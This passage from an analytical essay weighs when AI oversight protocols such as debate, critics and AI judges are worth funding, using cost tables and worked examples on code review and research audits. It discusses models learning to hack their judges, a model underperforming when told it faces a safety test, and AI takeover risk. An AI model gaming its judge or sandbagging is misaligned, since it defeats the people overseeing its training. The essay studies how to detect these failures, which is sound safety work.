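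Human errors can also be very regular. In the 2024 experiment on misleading answers, people seemed to judge a program by whether it passed a few easy tests. A strong model could easily learn that rule from their labels, and it would then approve programs that fail harder tests.

The objection has less force when the supervisor will be a weaker AI model, as in the future that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe. For human supervisors, a developer can test the objection directly by having people label a thousand examples with known answers, training the strong model on those labels, and counting how often it repeats the labellers' mistakes on new examples. At a dollar or two each, the labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, compared with the $18,000 that Anthropic spent on its agents.

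## Finding the crossover point and deciding what to fund

A developer can often find out for a few thousand dollars whether a protocol is worth funding, because that depends on measurable facts about the task, the judge and the critic. The questions below are ordered so that answering an early one can make later ones unnecessary.

### Five questions to ask in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
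| 1. Can a person judge the output reliably in affordable time? | Buy human labels and stop | Use an AI judge |
| 2. Do different judges make the same errors? | Go to question 3 | Take a majority vote, then go to question 4 |
| 3. Is the critic better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones? | Add one critique, or make the critic the judge | Pay for a better judge or some correct labels |
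| 4. Will the label drive many training steps? | Go to question 5 | Stop here |
| 5. Is there a trusted test set to detect failure? | Train, and check accuracy as training goes on | Do not train on the label for long |

To see whether labels are affordable, a developer can multiply the price of one label by the number needed. The developer also has to test whether the labels are reliable, for example by mixing programs with known bugs into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers with ten minutes per program were wrong about 31% of programs even before the model that wrote them was trained with RLHF.

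For the second question, the developer collects three verdicts on each of a few hundred answers whose correctness is known. Suppose single verdicts are right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority of three would be right 90% of the time. If the majority is right only 82% of the time, about 18 of the 20 errors per hundred verdicts come from answers that every judge gets wrong, and more votes will not help.

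The developer can use the same answers to settle the third question, but only if the gap between critic and judge is large, because with 150 right answers and 150 wrong ones, the margin of error on Youden's index is about 0.09. The developer should repeat the test after a short pilot run, because a critic that adds nothing on today's answers may catch a trick that the model learns in training.

A model can learn to exploit the judge over thousands of training steps, but not from a few hundred verdicts that only inform a release decision. A long training run therefore needs a trusted test set. In mathematics, one fixed set of problems works throughout the run because a program checks the answers, but for research reports, experts have to read new outputs at every checkpoint.

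### A ten-minute code review

If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, and reviewing 500 programs before a release costs $5,000. If the reviewers catch most of the known bugs, the procedure ends at the first question.

For training, however, a million human verdicts would cost $10 million, so the developer needs an AI judge. The table below assumes that a verdict costs 2 cents from a weaker model and 8 cents from a stronger one, that a critique from the stronger model also costs 8 cents, and that each program costs 50 cents to generate. The accuracy figures are also invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where a judge with a good critic did about as well as the critic. The last two columns use the break-even formula.

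| Source of the label | Price of verdict | Youden's index | Worth of label | Worth per dollar, including the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 2¢ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weaker judge, majority of three | 6¢ | 0.54 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Weaker judge with one critique | 10¢ | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Stronger model as judge | 8¢ | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.52 |

If programs cost nothing to generate, using the weaker judge alone would give the most value per dollar, because every alternative raises the cost by a larger factor than it raises the value. At 50 cents a program, supervision is a small part of the total cost, so the better labels are worth paying for. The stronger model should then be the judge, unless the developer does not trust it with the final verdict. Keeping the weaker judge and adding a critique instead loses about an eighth of the value.

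A million verdicts is roughly 1,000 training steps at 1,000 programs per step, which is long enough for judge hacking. To catch it, a developer can hold back a set of tasks with thorough hidden tests and check accuracy on them every hundred steps for little more than the cost of compute. Tests don't measure whether code is maintainable, so people still have to review some of it. Detecting a five-point fall through these reviews takes about 1,300 of them, or $13,000, per checkpoint. The developer can therefore start with a single judge and add a trained critic only if the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Debate training may take several times as many steps, which makes it an expensive precaution when failure is easy to detect.

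### A hundred-hour research audit

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation as an example of work that is hard to supervise. Auditing such a report would cost $9,000 if an expert charging $90 an hour needed 100 hours. If the report, its code and its logs totaled 3 million tokens, one reading by an AI model would cost $63 at GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $21 per million tokens.

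For a single report that will decide whether a drug trial goes ahead, the developer can afford the $9,000 audit and should pay for it. For hundreds of reports, it is cheaper to have a critic read everything and list its most serious objections, which an expert checks in two hours. This costs $243 per report.

Suppose a fifth of reports have a serious flaw. A full audit finds it 90% of the time, the critic and expert together find it half the time, and neither method rejects sound reports. With $9,000, the developer can audit one report and find 0.18 flaws on average, or have the critic and expert check 37 reports and find 3.7, about 20 times as many. But a report that passes the critic and expert's check has an 11% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 2.4% for one that passes a full audit.

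A sensible compromise is to check every report with the critic and give a random one in 20 a full audit, which adds an average of $450 per report. The random audits also measure how much the critic misses. The developer should try a plain AI judge on the same reports, since Yudelson and colleagues found that debate added little or nothing to a lone judge in catching sabotaged research.

Training on these verdicts is much harder to justify, because the procedure fails at the fifth question. Checking 1,300 reports would cost $11.7 million per checkpoint. A hundred audits would cost $900,000 but reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more. Planting errors in sound reports is cheaper, but it tests the judge on errors people thought of, and the model may have learned others. The developer would do better to train on shorter research tasks with checkable results, then pay for full audits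 of a small sample to see whether the improvement carries over.

### Why the crossover is a set of curves

The research audit also shows when a full debate could become cheaper than an expert. In the formal protocol by Li and colleagues, each debate has some minimum chance of exposing a flaw, which depends on how fragile the argument is. Suppose the developer runs enough debates to match the audit's 90% detection rate. In each one, two debaters read the 3 million tokens and an expert spends five minutes on the final judgement. The table gives the length of audit, in hours, above which the debates are cheaper:

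| Chance of exposing a flaw, per debate | Debates needed | At $21 per million tokens | At $2 per million tokens | With free tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 18 | 27 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 64 | 147 | 218 | 32 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 3,415 | 499 | 192 |

Each row is a different kind of task, so debate doesn't start to win at any single level of difficulty. With a 1-in-64 chance per debate, the hundred-hour audit is cheaper than debate at today's price of $21 per million tokens, but more expensive if the price falls below about $9. With a 1-in-1,000 chance, the audit is cheaper even if tokens are free, because the expert still has to judge 2,302 debates. These figures assume ideal debaters and a judge who never errs, so the real crossovers are higher.

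Expert time is unlikely to get much cheaper, so falling token prices favour debate over human labelling. But prices may not fall quickly for sufficiently capable models. Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the AI safety researcher, includes a segment on flat token prices. Small models already cost far less than $9 per million tokens, but they may not be able to find the flaw.

Cheaper tokens help debate much less when the baseline is a single AI judge, because they make both cheaper. If adding a critique doubles the cost of a verdict today, it will still double it when tokens cost a tenth as much.

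A critic also adds less when the judge is better. A perfect label is worth 1/J² times as much as one from a judge with a Youden's index of J. To be worth funding, even a perfect protocol can therefore cost at most four times as much per label as the judge when J is 0.5, and about 1.6 times as much when J is 0.8. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, using a stronger judge cut debate's lead from 14 points to 3.3. So as judges improve on any fixed task, the case for using a single judge tends to get stronger, and debate has its best chance on new tasks where judges still do badly.

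### The case for funding protocols before they win

Few developers would buy much debate on these numbers. The argument for funding it anyway has four premises:

1. Models will produce work that no affordable direct judge can assess.
2. Protocols take years to develop.
3. When direct judging fails, it will be too late to start.
4. Null results today are weak evidence about how protocols will perform then.

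Simple graders might keep pace with the models they grade, in which case the first premise would be false. Google DeepMind's debate team thinks strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward. But a single judge doesn't have to stay fixed, because a developer can replace or retrain it halfway through a run. The DeepMind experiment did not include a judge updated this way as a baseline.

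The history of debate supports the claim about lead time. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and the DeepMind comparison with a single AI judge in training came in August 2026. The theory still has gaps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what debate needs besides the protocol itself: guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

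AI may shorten the wait, though. Anthropic's agents found better weak-to-strong methods in only five days. If such agents can soon do most of the research, a dollar will buy more research later than it does now. But even Resolution, a new nonprofit betting on automated alignment research, is not confident that it will work in time. Models make mistakes that are hard to catch in work that depends on a researcher's taste.

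Christiano argued against waiting as early as 2016. *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026) quotes his objection to the attitude that researchers will know how to solve the problem when they reach it. He reasoned that developers might build very capable AI without fundamentally new ideas, so researchers could already study the systems they would have to align. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, likewise describes "a limited window" for influencing how superintelligence is built.

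But very short timelines weaken the case for slow research programmes, unless more money can speed them up. Suppose a protocol takes three years to develop, and the choice is between starting now and starting in two years. Starting now makes a difference only if the need arises between three and five years from now, because neither plan delivers in time before then and both do after that.

The fourth premise is true of many experiments. Irving wrote in a discussion of prover-estimator debate that later scalable oversight experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more experiments with human participants and datasets that probe the problem directly.

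A null result should change someone's mind more when the experiment had more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose a funder gives a protocol a 50% chance of working, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. A null result should lower that chance to 42% if the test had 30% power, and to about 10% if it had 90% power. Weak null results also add up, so five independent ones at 30% power should lower the chance to 18%. Someone who still says 50% after those five needs to explain what the experiments had in common that made them all miss the effect.

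If small experiments transfer poorly to future models, then positive results, such as the two points that debate gained in DeepMind's mathematics experiment, are weak evidence too. And if no null result could ever count against a protocol, the claim that it will eventually work is untestable and gives a funder no basis for choosing that protocol over another.

One remedy is to set milestones in advance. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) does this for a rival approach at the nonprofit Transluce. He proposes training a model to predict the results of experiments on another model, such as whether it performs worse when told it is taking a safety test. Running the experiment provides the correct answer, so no judge has to grade the predictions, although the experiment itself may use an AI judge's ratings as measurements. The plan scales up in stages, each meant to show whether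 the project is on track. A debate programme could similarly commit to cutting its budget if trained debaters fail to beat an equally expensive single judge on, say, three kinds of task where the critic is clearly better than the judge.

### What the main researchers want to prioritise

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to keep developing debate as a training method. They plan to move on to fuzzy tasks and to stop the critic from hacking the judge, perhaps with different protocols or rules in the judge's prompt. They prioritize catching mistakes in ordinary training over training on datasets meant to teach honesty or discourage scheming.

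Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 debate paper, is now chief scientist of Resolution. The organisation is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. It says debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria that exist in theory. It also believes that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

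Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. In a debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, he said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement. This disagreement matters more for funding than any measurement of judge accuracy, because if Yudkowsky is right, a better protocol will not be enough without much better institutions to use it.

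In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the papers that introduced debate and iterated amplification, had more urgent priorities than such protocols. Speaking as a private citizen shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

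According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's advice as pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. On this view, good graders are worth funding now, but their main benefit is more time to find a lasting solution.

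### Separate budgets for deployment, experiments and theory

Funding for this research has grown quickly. Irving's former team at the UK AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it, according to the company's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as reported in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

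Only part of that money will go to scalable oversight, because Resolution also plans to work on subjects such as learning theory and game theory. The grant is therefore evidence that a large funder accepts the case for investing early in alignment theory, but not that the funder has chosen debate in particular.

Labs have disclosed much less use of these protocols than research on them. The DeepMind post describes experiments and does not mention using debate to train a released model. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data, but only as an experiment.

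Money for deployment should go to whichever method passes the five questions at current prices. Usually that means human labels for short items, a strong AI judge for large volumes, and a single critique where the critic has outperformed the judge. Part of this budget should pay for the trusted test set, which the developer needs whichever method performs best.

Experiments deserve funding when their results could change those purchases. Several important comparisons are still missing:

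- debate training against a single judge that gets the same amount of compute
- a trained critic against a fixed one, with the same solver and the same number of steps
- human judges of a debate against people who spend the same time with a search engine
- critics that deliberately try to mislead the judge, and not just honestly mistaken ones

The human-graded comparison priced earlier at $224,000 would take about 0.14% of Resolution's grant. But Resolution says it will not do large training runs, so tests at the scale of the best models will probably depend on the companies that own those models.

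Label prices are the wrong measure for theory. Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. It does not expect to prove them for neural networks and will have to make assumptions about how training works. A funder can reasonably ask which doubtful assumption a project would remove, such as the need for a critic that knows where the flaw is, and how an experiment could then check the remaining ones. Theorists can also find that something is impossible. Resolution says it may need to "yell" if it finds only obstacles, which is one reason it stays independent of the AI companies. A proof that realistic debaters cannot escape obfuscated arguments would be a good reason to cancel the larger debate experiments before paying for them.
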